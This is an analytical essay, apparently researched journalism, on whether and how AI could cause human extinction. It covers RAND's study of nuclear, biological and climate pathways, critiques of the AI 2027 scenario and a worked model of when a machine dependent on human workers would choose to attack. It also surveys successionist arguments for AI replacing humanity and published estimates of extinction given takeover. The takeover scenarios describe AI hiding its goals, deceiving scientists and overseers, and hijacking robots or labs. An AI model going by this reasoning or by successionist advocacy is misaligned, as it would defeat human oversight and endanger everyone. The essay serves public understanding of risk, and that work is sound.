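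| Engineered disease | Plausibly | A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would have to be dealt with separately |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | Factories could make enough of these gases to leave nowhere habitable, if nobody noticed and stopped them |

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. He lists four things an AI would need to do. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help, hiding what it was doing for long enough, and keep going without human support, because there would still be survivors to deal with after society started to collapse. In his view, an AI that couldn't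 do all four would fail, but someone could plausibly build one that could, perhaps without intending to.

The study is the most careful attempt so far to check the physical part of the story, and its results are worse for the sceptics than its headline findings suggest. The researchers set out to defend a hypothesis and found two ways it might be false.

Their requirement that the AI aim at extinction is too strong, though. Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is fair for a war or a plague that someone has to organise. But the three threats don't include an industry that makes the planet uninhabitable as it grows, which would only require the machines to keep building. An AI given a harmless goal might also come to aim at extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, gave CBS News the example of a machine that is told to reduce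 carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and concludes that the best method is to get rid of people.

The requirement for physical control matters more at present. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND found that AI can't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems have strict safeguards. The researchers warned that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI broke into those systems. In their biological attack scenario, humans still oversee and carry out the attack.

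### Can anyone test these claims?

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly of human extinction. The Los Angeles Times reports that he said specific scenarios were very difficult to convey and that he needed to work on it. The same month, CNN asked both sides of the debate how extinction would happen, in a report that Scripps News carried as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

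Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. On nuclear weapons, she said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to be carried in on a USB drive.

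Soares replied that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes ours. He and others who share his view think the details don't matter, because a machine that had improved itself far enough would find methods no human has imagined.

This reply answers the objection about nuclear facilities but makes the claim even harder to falsify. If a critic shows that one method wouldn't work, Soares can always say that the machine would use a better one. People who argue this way often point to chess, where you can be sure a strong program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. But that confidence comes from the records of millions of games, and there are no records of conflicts between superintelligences and civilisations. The world, unlike a chessboard, might also contain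 few winning moves for a player that starts with almost nothing.

Khlaaf's objection applies more to some parts of the argument than to others. We can test whether current systems hide their goals, whether they resist shutdown, and how fast robots learn to build other robots. *AI 2027* also gave dates that could be checked against events, and its forecasts were revised when progress turned out slower than in the story. Nobody can test in advance the last step, from a superintelligence with bad goals to the death of everyone, so the case for it has to rest on arguments about motives and physical limits.

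Adding detail doesn't make that step more probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A critic who finds one bad step has refuted that story, but many other stories may end the same way.

### How hard is the biology?

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, criticised the biology. He compared making a deadly virus to building with Lego without the instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake ruins the result. If a good design were enough, he said, inventing drugs would be easy. He also pointed out that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police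 control the materials.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could trick a person into doing the work. Many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system misleading one of them. Soares suggested that an AI might not need to trick anyone, because it could use an automated biological laboratory.

Xing's argument is stronger than Larsen's as long as the AI is working in secret in today's world. A deceived scientist would still face all the practical difficulties Xing describes, and would have to buy controlled materials without knowing why they mattered. An automated laboratory would need supplies too. Larsen's reply shows how an AI could have experiments carried out, but not how it could get a difficult one to work, unless we assume that its intelligence replaces most of the trial and error.

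The race ending of *AI 2027* avoids much of this problem. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, machines have been running factories and laboratories for about two years with the approval of both governments. They have had ample time for failed experiments, and the people who would have enforced the controls take their advice. Xing's objection is therefore strong against a sudden attack by an escaped program but much weaker against an attack by machines that already run the economy. RAND's main doubt about disease was how an AI would reach isolated communities. In the story, drones from those factories reach them.

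Xing also complained of "handwaving". He thinks vague appeals to an unfathomable intelligence are fine in conversation, but that laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. This standard is reasonable for deciding which laboratory supplies to regulate, but it is harder to apply to a danger that would become measurable only when it was too late to act.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research programme and now invests in AI companies, told CBS News that such scenarios almost assume that tiny errors grow into catastrophes while nobody pays attention for a decade. In *AI 2027* people do pay attention. The safety team sends urgent memos, and the committee knows about the lies but votes to carry on because it fears losing to China. Only about two and a half years pass between the vote and the deaths. Ng's objection still has some force, because the plot also requires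 the press, the public and every other government to lose the argument or be won over.

Other critics discuss why people believe these stories. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments are "sci-fi" and help the AI companies to recruit. Herbert Lin, a nuclear risk researcher at Stanford, told CNN that there is something seductive about making a computer spring to life, and that this leads people to expect limitless progress. Even if both are right about why people find the stories attractive, the stories could still be true.

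### Machines that still need people

Both stories have to account for the machines' dependence on people. A machine that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and chip factories it needs, and the mines and ports that supply them.

This affects when an attack would make sense. Let L be the share of its industry that a machine would lose if it killed everyone now, and M the share it would lose if it did so a year later, when robots could do more of the work. Let r be the chance that people discover its plans and defeat it during that year. Ignoring everything else, the machine does better to wait when

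(1 − r)(1 − M) > 1 − L

Suppose an AI would lose 90 percent of its industry if it attacked now and 60 percent if it attacked next year, with a 20 percent chance of being defeated in between. Waiting leaves it with an expected 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of its industry, and attacking now leaves it with 10 percent, so it waits despite the danger. Once robots do nearly all the work, it might lose only 2 percent by attacking now and 1 percent by attacking next year. Even a 5 percent chance of defeat then makes attacking now better, because it keeps 98 percent instead of an expected 94 percent. But if people have become so weak that the chance of defeat is only 0.1 percent, waiting is slightly better again. Consensus-1 is in this last position, so it can wait until it wants the land.

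The calculation probably understates the problem for the machine. Industries depend on one another, so losing a small part can stop the whole system. For example, a chip factory that has 99 percent of what it needs may produce nothing.

*AI 2027* allows very little time for robots to take over all this work. It forecasts that economic growth will speed up roughly thirtyfold. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so it would then double about every eight months. If the zones are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output grows at that rate, they will have made about 55 million by the middle of 2030, or one for every 65 or so people who now have a job.

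This might be enough, because robots don't sleep and much of the work humans do is feeding, housing, teaching and nursing other humans, which would no longer be necessary. But the robots would also have to repair each other and replace every specialist whose knowledge had never been written down. The short version of AI 2027 has the AI attack once there is "a sufficient number of robots". A cautious AI would want to be very sure of that number, because it would discover a mistake only after killing the people who could help.

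Soares expects people to build those robots themselves. He told CNN that robots able to build power plants, factories and more robots would in some sense be "a new mechanical life form", and that humanity could pass the point of no return without noticing. Elon Musk wants to build self-replicating robots, but he has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing his Optimus robot to consumers, and robots don't yet build millions of other robots. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that the change could be abrupt once the machines exist, because a software update might be enough to make millions of robots bought for ordinary work serve a hostile AI.

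A machine's dependence on human workers protects people from extinction much better than from takeover. The machine could still pay or threaten the workers, or control the governments that direct them. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that it would then have no need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never get it back. It could use some people against the rest, and take as long as it liked to replace the workers. The isolated communities RAND describes would be safe from a single quick attack, but perhaps not from a machine that could search for them for centuries.

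## Has anyone argued that being replaced by machines would be good?

Yes, a few people have. They see the replacement of humans by machines as a way of handing on civilisation, which is called succession, and their critics call them successionists. They have begun to organise. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. When a former congressman told the audience that AI could remain just a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

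Successionists claim that succession is inevitable, that it would be good, and that humans should help it along. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule people permanently and sees no way to avoid it. He doesn't want this to happen, but he prefers it to everyone dying.

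Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a larger group of people who reject rule by AI but want uploaded or enhanced versions of themselves to replace ordinary humans.

### Machines as children

Moravec, who predicted that the machines' descendants would come back from space and take the Earth, did not think this would be a tragedy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

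1. What matters most about people is their knowledge and culture, not their genes.
2. Machines will inherit that knowledge and culture from us, as children do.
3. They will be able to take it much further than biological humans can.
4. Parents should want their children to outdo them.

Hans Moravec concluded in *Robot* that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they have nothing left to contribute. He accepts human death as well as retirement, since the people who retire comfortably in his scenario do not survive the machines' takeover. His comparison of the machines to children is weakest here. Parents expect to die before their children, but they don't expect to die because their children want their property.

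The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs would literally be our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that evolved creatures are indulgent towards descendants who are very different from them, but wary even of similar rivals. He counts as a descendant anything we cause to exist that shares our tendencies, with or without DNA. By this definition, a novelist's descendants include later novels influenced by the novelist's work. He considers AIs unusually good descendants because they are absorbing nearly everything they can from our culture.

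Hanson says that future AIs are our descendants, not rivals living alongside us, but a machine could be both if it needed the same land as the people who built it. Evolution may have made us indulgent towards our offspring, but that doesn't show that we should indulge AIs. A reader of Hanson's post also doubted that people value descendants as such, and thought they care instead about particular people and about humanity.

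### Sutton's case for accepting succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave four premises:

1. Humanity has no single government and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
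4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Power will therefore pass to AIs, or to humans augmented by AI. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because countries that disagree about much else still agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a ban on superintelligence would have to hold forever to prevent the outcome Sutton predicts. The fourth premise fits the history of humans and other animals, but it fits relations among humans less well, since the cleverest people seldom run countries.

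Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly. His reasons for welcoming it are looser. He thinks the universe has passed through great stages, from dust and stars to planets and then life, and that the next stage is minds that can design other minds. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly poor, so he is open to change. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Schmidhuber took a similar view in a 2012 talk, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, when he told his audience to be content with humanity's role as "a small stepping stone".

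A later stage of the universe isn't better just because it comes later, since a universe full of paperclips would also be a later stage. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, pointed out that kinship isn't a sufficient reason to welcome our successors either, because the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them.

Sutton's position on human death is unclear. On the podcast, he agreed that people should seek voluntary change instead of having it imposed on them. But in an earlier talk, he asked his audience to imagine that AIs had taken over and killed everyone, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A person can accept that something will eventually come after humans and still think it would be terrible if it killed them all.

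### Shiller's voluntary extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful argument, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It has four premises:

1. We will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant traits we like, including consciousness and the capacity for joy.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if the cost to ourselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
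4. The Earth's resources are finite, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.

Shiller concludes that once we can build such creatures, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

The third premise needs the most defence. Suppose we let the climate warm because it is profitable. Over a century, this would change who meets whom and which children are born, so the people in the hotter world would not have existed in the cooler one. As long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think the choice would be wrong. Shiller argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, it is hard to deny that we should make it much better for a small sacrifice. In both cases, we are choosing between a happier population and a less happy one.

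He rules out both force and suicide, so nobody would have to die early. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

But Shiller doesn't say anyone should be stopped from having biological children. A voluntary programme would probably shrink humanity without ending it, because if just 1 percent of people kept having enough children to replace themselves, there would be 80 million humans in every generation.

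We may also lose more than he allows, because many people would find their lives less meaningful if nobody came after them. The philosopher John Danaher uses this concern to argue for artificial descendants. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he suggests that our lives are meaningful partly because human-like lives will continue after them, and that machines could live those lives. People could create such machines and have human children too.

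Shiller answers three other objections. Some people think struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Others would rather improve humans. He expects starting from scratch to be easier, and he adds that improved humans would still need farms. Still others value humanity for the sake of diversity. He says artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and a few small human communities could remain.

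The point about farms is strong only if the successors are confined to the Earth. The Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that successors able to live in space would gain very little by taking it too. Someone who wanted the greatest possible total well-being would still take it, but Shiller's principle doesn't require that.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella bases his argument on the value of "potentia", which means roughly the whole range of powers that living things can use to survive and flourish. He thinks human happiness and love are a tiny part of what is possible, and that a posthuman intelligence could have far more potentia than we do. He also thinks humans can't stay in charge forever, and mocks the hope of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He concludes that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a worthy successor and let it steer the future.

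For Faggella, such a successor must be far more capable and intelligent than humans. It must also be conscious, preferably with a much richer inner life than ours, and must keep developing new powers and forms. He calls this continued development autopoiesis, a biological term for self-creation.

*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two views. Under "control successionism", humans stop steering the future. Under "experiential successionism", only AIs are left to have experiences, and the universe is still good and perhaps better. Faggella clearly holds the first view. David Shapiro, in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), takes him to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A reader who defended Faggella against the No Set Gauge essay thought he was only questioning whether humans need to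 be in charge. His argument doesn't guarantee that people will survive, though it doesn't require anyone to kill them.

The essay also attacks Faggella's idea of value. If complexity is what matters, random noise may be the most valuable thing there is, because it is the most complex on a common mathematical definition. Choosing entropy instead would make a dispersed cloud of gas the ideal. The essay accuses Faggella of avoiding this problem by inventing his own word. His requirement that a successor be conscious rules out some of these results, since a gas cloud feels nothing.

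| | Is succession inevitable? | Would it be good? | Should humans help? | What happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes | They retire, and later die when machines take the Earth |
| Sutton | Yes | It can be | They should prepare for it and embrace it | He wants change to be voluntary, but doubts that the worst case would be so bad |
| Shiller | He makes no such claim | Yes, if the successors have much better lives | Yes, though he leaves open whether it is a duty | They live out their lives and have few or no biological children |
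| Faggella | Human rule can't last | Only if the successor is worthy | Yes, by building a worthy one | They give up control, with no guarantee of survival |

### Did Larry Page call Elon Musk a speciesist?

The best-known defence of machines replacing humans came from Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, in a conversation with Elon Musk. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in the extract reprinted in *The control key* (2023), they spoke at Musk's 2013 birthday celebration in Napa Valley. Musk warned that AI might make humans extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. He then accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

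Other accounts broadly agree about the quarrel but not its date. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, put the party in July 2015. Tegmark, who says he heard the argument, described it in *Life 3.0*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Tegmark's summary of Page's view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Musk gave a harsher version in 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express's *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, he said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk also told the jury that he had helped found OpenAI in response to Page, so he had an interest in making Page sound alarming. The jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against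 OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, not what Page had said.

The evidence for the insult is fairly strong, since Tegmark witnessed it and wrote about it years before the lawsuit. The claim that Page would accept everyone's death comes only from Musk. Page doesn't appear to have given his own version in public.

Musk may since have moved closer to Page's view. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post as approval of replacing humanity.

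It would be fair to accuse someone of speciesism if they cared about a human's pain and ignored the same pain in a machine, but not if they simply object to being killed, since they would also object to being killed by a human.

### What do we owe to people who are alive now?

Many critics of succession think that people have a right not to be killed, however wonderful their replacements. A hospital may not kill a patient to make room for a happier one. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on their book's website. They compare killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision to the behaviour of a supervillain.

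This is a strong objection to Moravec's ending and to Sutton's worst case. It doesn't apply to Shiller's argument, because he agrees that nobody should be forced out. To reject his argument, you need a reason to want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

One possible reason to oppose replacement is attachment to humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* favours a future in which our actual descendants spread through space, even if AI successors would spread faster and enjoy more total well-being. It supports building a worthy AI successor only if human extinction is almost certain anyway. Shiller thinks such attachments resemble biases in favour of one's own race or sex.

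The No Set Gauge essay defends attachment with a story about a "Forest Successionist", who offers to replace a wood with plastic plants that have more of every quality you can name. You might refuse because you like real plants, and you needn't prove that they are objectively better. One reader replied that plastic plants would obviously make a worse forest, but that he or she would gladly replace many poorer forests with a better living one, with trees as tall as redwoods and no mosquitoes. The same reader pointed out that if people may pursue their own goals without justifying them, machines could claim the same right. Another reader thought the Forest Successionist was clearly right and couldn't see the objection.

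Attachment does give people a reason to refuse to step aside. It gives machines no reason to respect the refusal.

### Would the successors be worth having?

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and don't object to successors in principle. They say they care about minds of every kind, including those with bodies and values unlike ours, an outlook they call cosmopolitan. But they think a superintelligence built with current methods probably wouldn't share that outlook. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, and it could take resources that other civilisations, including alien ones, needed.

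Soares illustrates this with a parable about an AI that burns the Earth's living things for fuel, destroys young alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows to satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are very complex, because no two puppets say the same thing, but the AI has no feelings and nobody is watching.

Machine successors might not be conscious. Suppose they would have ten times as much well-being as humans if they were, and none if they weren't. Replacing humans would increase expected well-being if the chance of consciousness were above 10 percent. At 20 percent, expected well-being would be twice what humans have, but there would also be an 80 percent chance that nobody was left to feel anything. Shiller himself considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds existed. Creating successors without replacing humans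 would avoid most of that risk.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggests other tests in *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Astral Codex Ten. He says he would be more willing to accept being replaced by AIs if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. He notes that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music.

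Most defenders of succession would also reject Soares's puppet shows. Faggella's requirements exclude them, and so do Shiller's first two premises. But Shiller's premises assume that developers can choose what a new mind will be like, which is much of what people mean by solving alignment. His argument therefore gives nobody a reason to build a superintelligence before developers can do that. Developers with that much control could also build one that was happy to share the solar system with humans.

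The sharper dispute is with people who expect good successors to emerge without that control. Page reportedly wanted to let the best minds win. Sutton doubts there are universal values for us to teach. In a 2025 talk covered in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated*, he recommended "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose. But competition favours minds that are good at winning, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, those minds could have almost any goal. Patel suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, by giving them sound values without planning their whole lives. Sutton is wary of anyone deciding how the future should go, but developers already influence a machine's values when they train it, whether they mean to or not.

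## How likely do people think each outcome is?

When public figures give a probability of human extinction from AI, they usually mean the chance that it happens at all. That figure combines the chance that machines take over with the chance that they then kill everyone. Leaving aside extinction without a takeover, for example in a war that people fight with AI-designed weapons,

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

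Two people can agree on the overall chance of extinction and still disagree about how machines would treat us. One might give takeover a 40 percent chance and extinction after it 25 percent, while the other gives 11 percent and 90 percent. Both arrive at about 10 percent overall. Few people have tried to estimate how likely machines would be to leave, spare people or kill them after a takeover.

### Greenblatt's estimate

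In a 2025 Redwood Research post on deaths from AI takeover, Greenblatt tried to estimate how likely each outcome is, though he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He leaves out takeovers in which machines gain power by making deals with people and largely keeping them. He defines extinction as the takeover causing all humans to be dead within 300 years. He counts people as dead if machines change them into someone very different without their informed consent, but he doesn't count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to die out.

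He starts with deaths from the machines' industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the machines have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the machines are impatient or racing each other. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

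0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70 percent. He then makes two small adjustments. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the machines care much more than slightly, which would overcome some of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15 and the result rises to 72 percent. The machines might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain how he gets from 25 to 15.

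Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction because machines want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, at 4 percent. He adds 5 percent for extinction during the takeover or while the machines are securing their power. He expects weaker machines to kill more people at this stage, because they would otherwise find it harder to be sure of winning.

The three figures add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. Adding them slightly overstates the chance of extinction, because humanity can die out only once. If the causes were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22.5 percent, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the three figures.

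For the 75 percent of cases without extinction, he guesses that an average of 35 percent of people die. The expected share of humanity that dies is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about four billion people. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that machines would care at least a little, and Greenblatt writes that he ran out of time to discuss his reasons for it in detail. One of his readers put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader gave about 1 percent each to preferences left over from training and to acausal trade, and 5 to 10 percent to the prospect of dealing with aliens. Those numbers lower the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from 68 percent to between 8 and 12 percent.

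### Levin, Christiano and Soares

John Clark Levin, a researcher who replied to Greenblatt, expects either few people or almost everyone to die. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would stop the machines early or the machines would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the rest survive. He compares this to air accidents, which usually kill nobody but, when fatal, often kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue machine would calmly work out how few resources it would need to spare people, since today's AIs often seem deranged when they defy their users.

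Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He concludes that expected deaths after a takeover would be around 89 percent. We can reproduce that figure by treating the whole 63 percent as cases without a takeover, and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the 8 percent:

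(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 0.89

If he did it this way, he did not allow for a takeover in which hardly anyone dies. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths after a takeover would be 33/47, or 70 percent.

Christiano wrote in 2023, under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. He thinks machines could easily care a little about people but might still kill them while fighting each other or trying to win control. He still sounded uncertain when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people "could die" as a result.

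Soares is close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In September 2026, Scripps News quoted him as saying that this meant "the last human drawing the last breath". He finds it moderately likely that a machine would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build the facsimile he warned of instead of keeping real people. Greenblatt would also count most people replaced in this way as dead, so the two disagree mainly about whether a machine with a little concern would direct it at the people who actually exist.

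| | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction, given takeover | About 25% | Machines probably care slightly about people, and that is usually enough |
| Greenblatt | Expected share of people killed, given takeover | About 50% | The same, but a takeover can kill many people even if machines care |
| Levin | Expected share of people killed, given takeover | About 89% | People fight back, so machines that win finish them off |
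| Christiano | Billions of deaths, given takeover | About 50% | Slight concern is plausible, but conflict could override it |
| Soares | Everyone dies, given superintelligence built with current methods | Near certainty | Machines won't care about actual people at all |

### The figures that made the news

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the overall figures much more widely known. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was more than 10 percent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers present chatbots a low extinction risk but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

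If takeover is the only route to extinction, Hubinger's public figure is compatible with different chances of a takeover within ten years. If extinction has a 25 percent chance of following a takeover, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's figure implies a more than 40 percent chance of a takeover. If extinction after a takeover is nearly certain, the implied chance is only a little more than 10 percent.

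Hinton told the BBC the same week that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he says it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent. The next month he gave The Guardian a figure of 10 to 20 percent for the coming decades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). These numbers don't quite agree, since a steady risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) over thirty years, but we shouldn't expect rough guesses to match to within a few percentage points.

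Other well-known estimates cover a broader range of outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include catastrophes that most people survive.

Sceptics seldom give percentages. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks an AI catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Andrew Ng told CBS News that he saw no plausible path from AI to extinction. He thinks faster AI progress would lower the total risk of extinction, because AI could help defend us against threats such as asteroids.

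The best-known estimates below 1 percent come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, debated the risks to humanity for several months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' median was 3 percent. Individual answers ranged from below one in a million to above a third.

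These forecasts are dated, because the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both groups also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did. This suggests they underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about what such AI would do.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys. In 2023 it asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

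The latest edition of the AI Impacts survey has a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent, from 1,489 answers. According to the Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The answers therefore can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

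The apparent doubling of the median is weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few of them change their minds. Small changes in wording can have the same effect. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers in 2023 to one of three versions of the question, which produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. The version with the higher median was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Describing a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

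Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that framing questions around extinction encourages extreme answers. Wording does affect answers in AI surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for machines outperforming people differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating all labour or doing every task.

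Who is asked matters even more. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the 2023 question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The slightly different wording and the two years that had passed may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be worried about AI risk.

AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. Most arguments that AI would cause extinction depend on that idea, so many survey respondents may be estimating the risk without knowing those arguments.

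*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes answers from 241 models built by 33 developers. Their answers are hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from text that includes the human estimates.

### Has anyone asked about departure?

None of these surveys has a separate question about machines leaving the Earth or losing interest in people. The AI Impacts survey combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so researchers who are sure that machines would keep people in comfortable captivity should give the same answer as those who are sure that machines would kill everyone. Researchers who expect machines to leave peacefully should answer close to zero, and so should those who think nobody will ever build a superintelligence.

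Other studies use thresholds far below extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or $100 billion in losses. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

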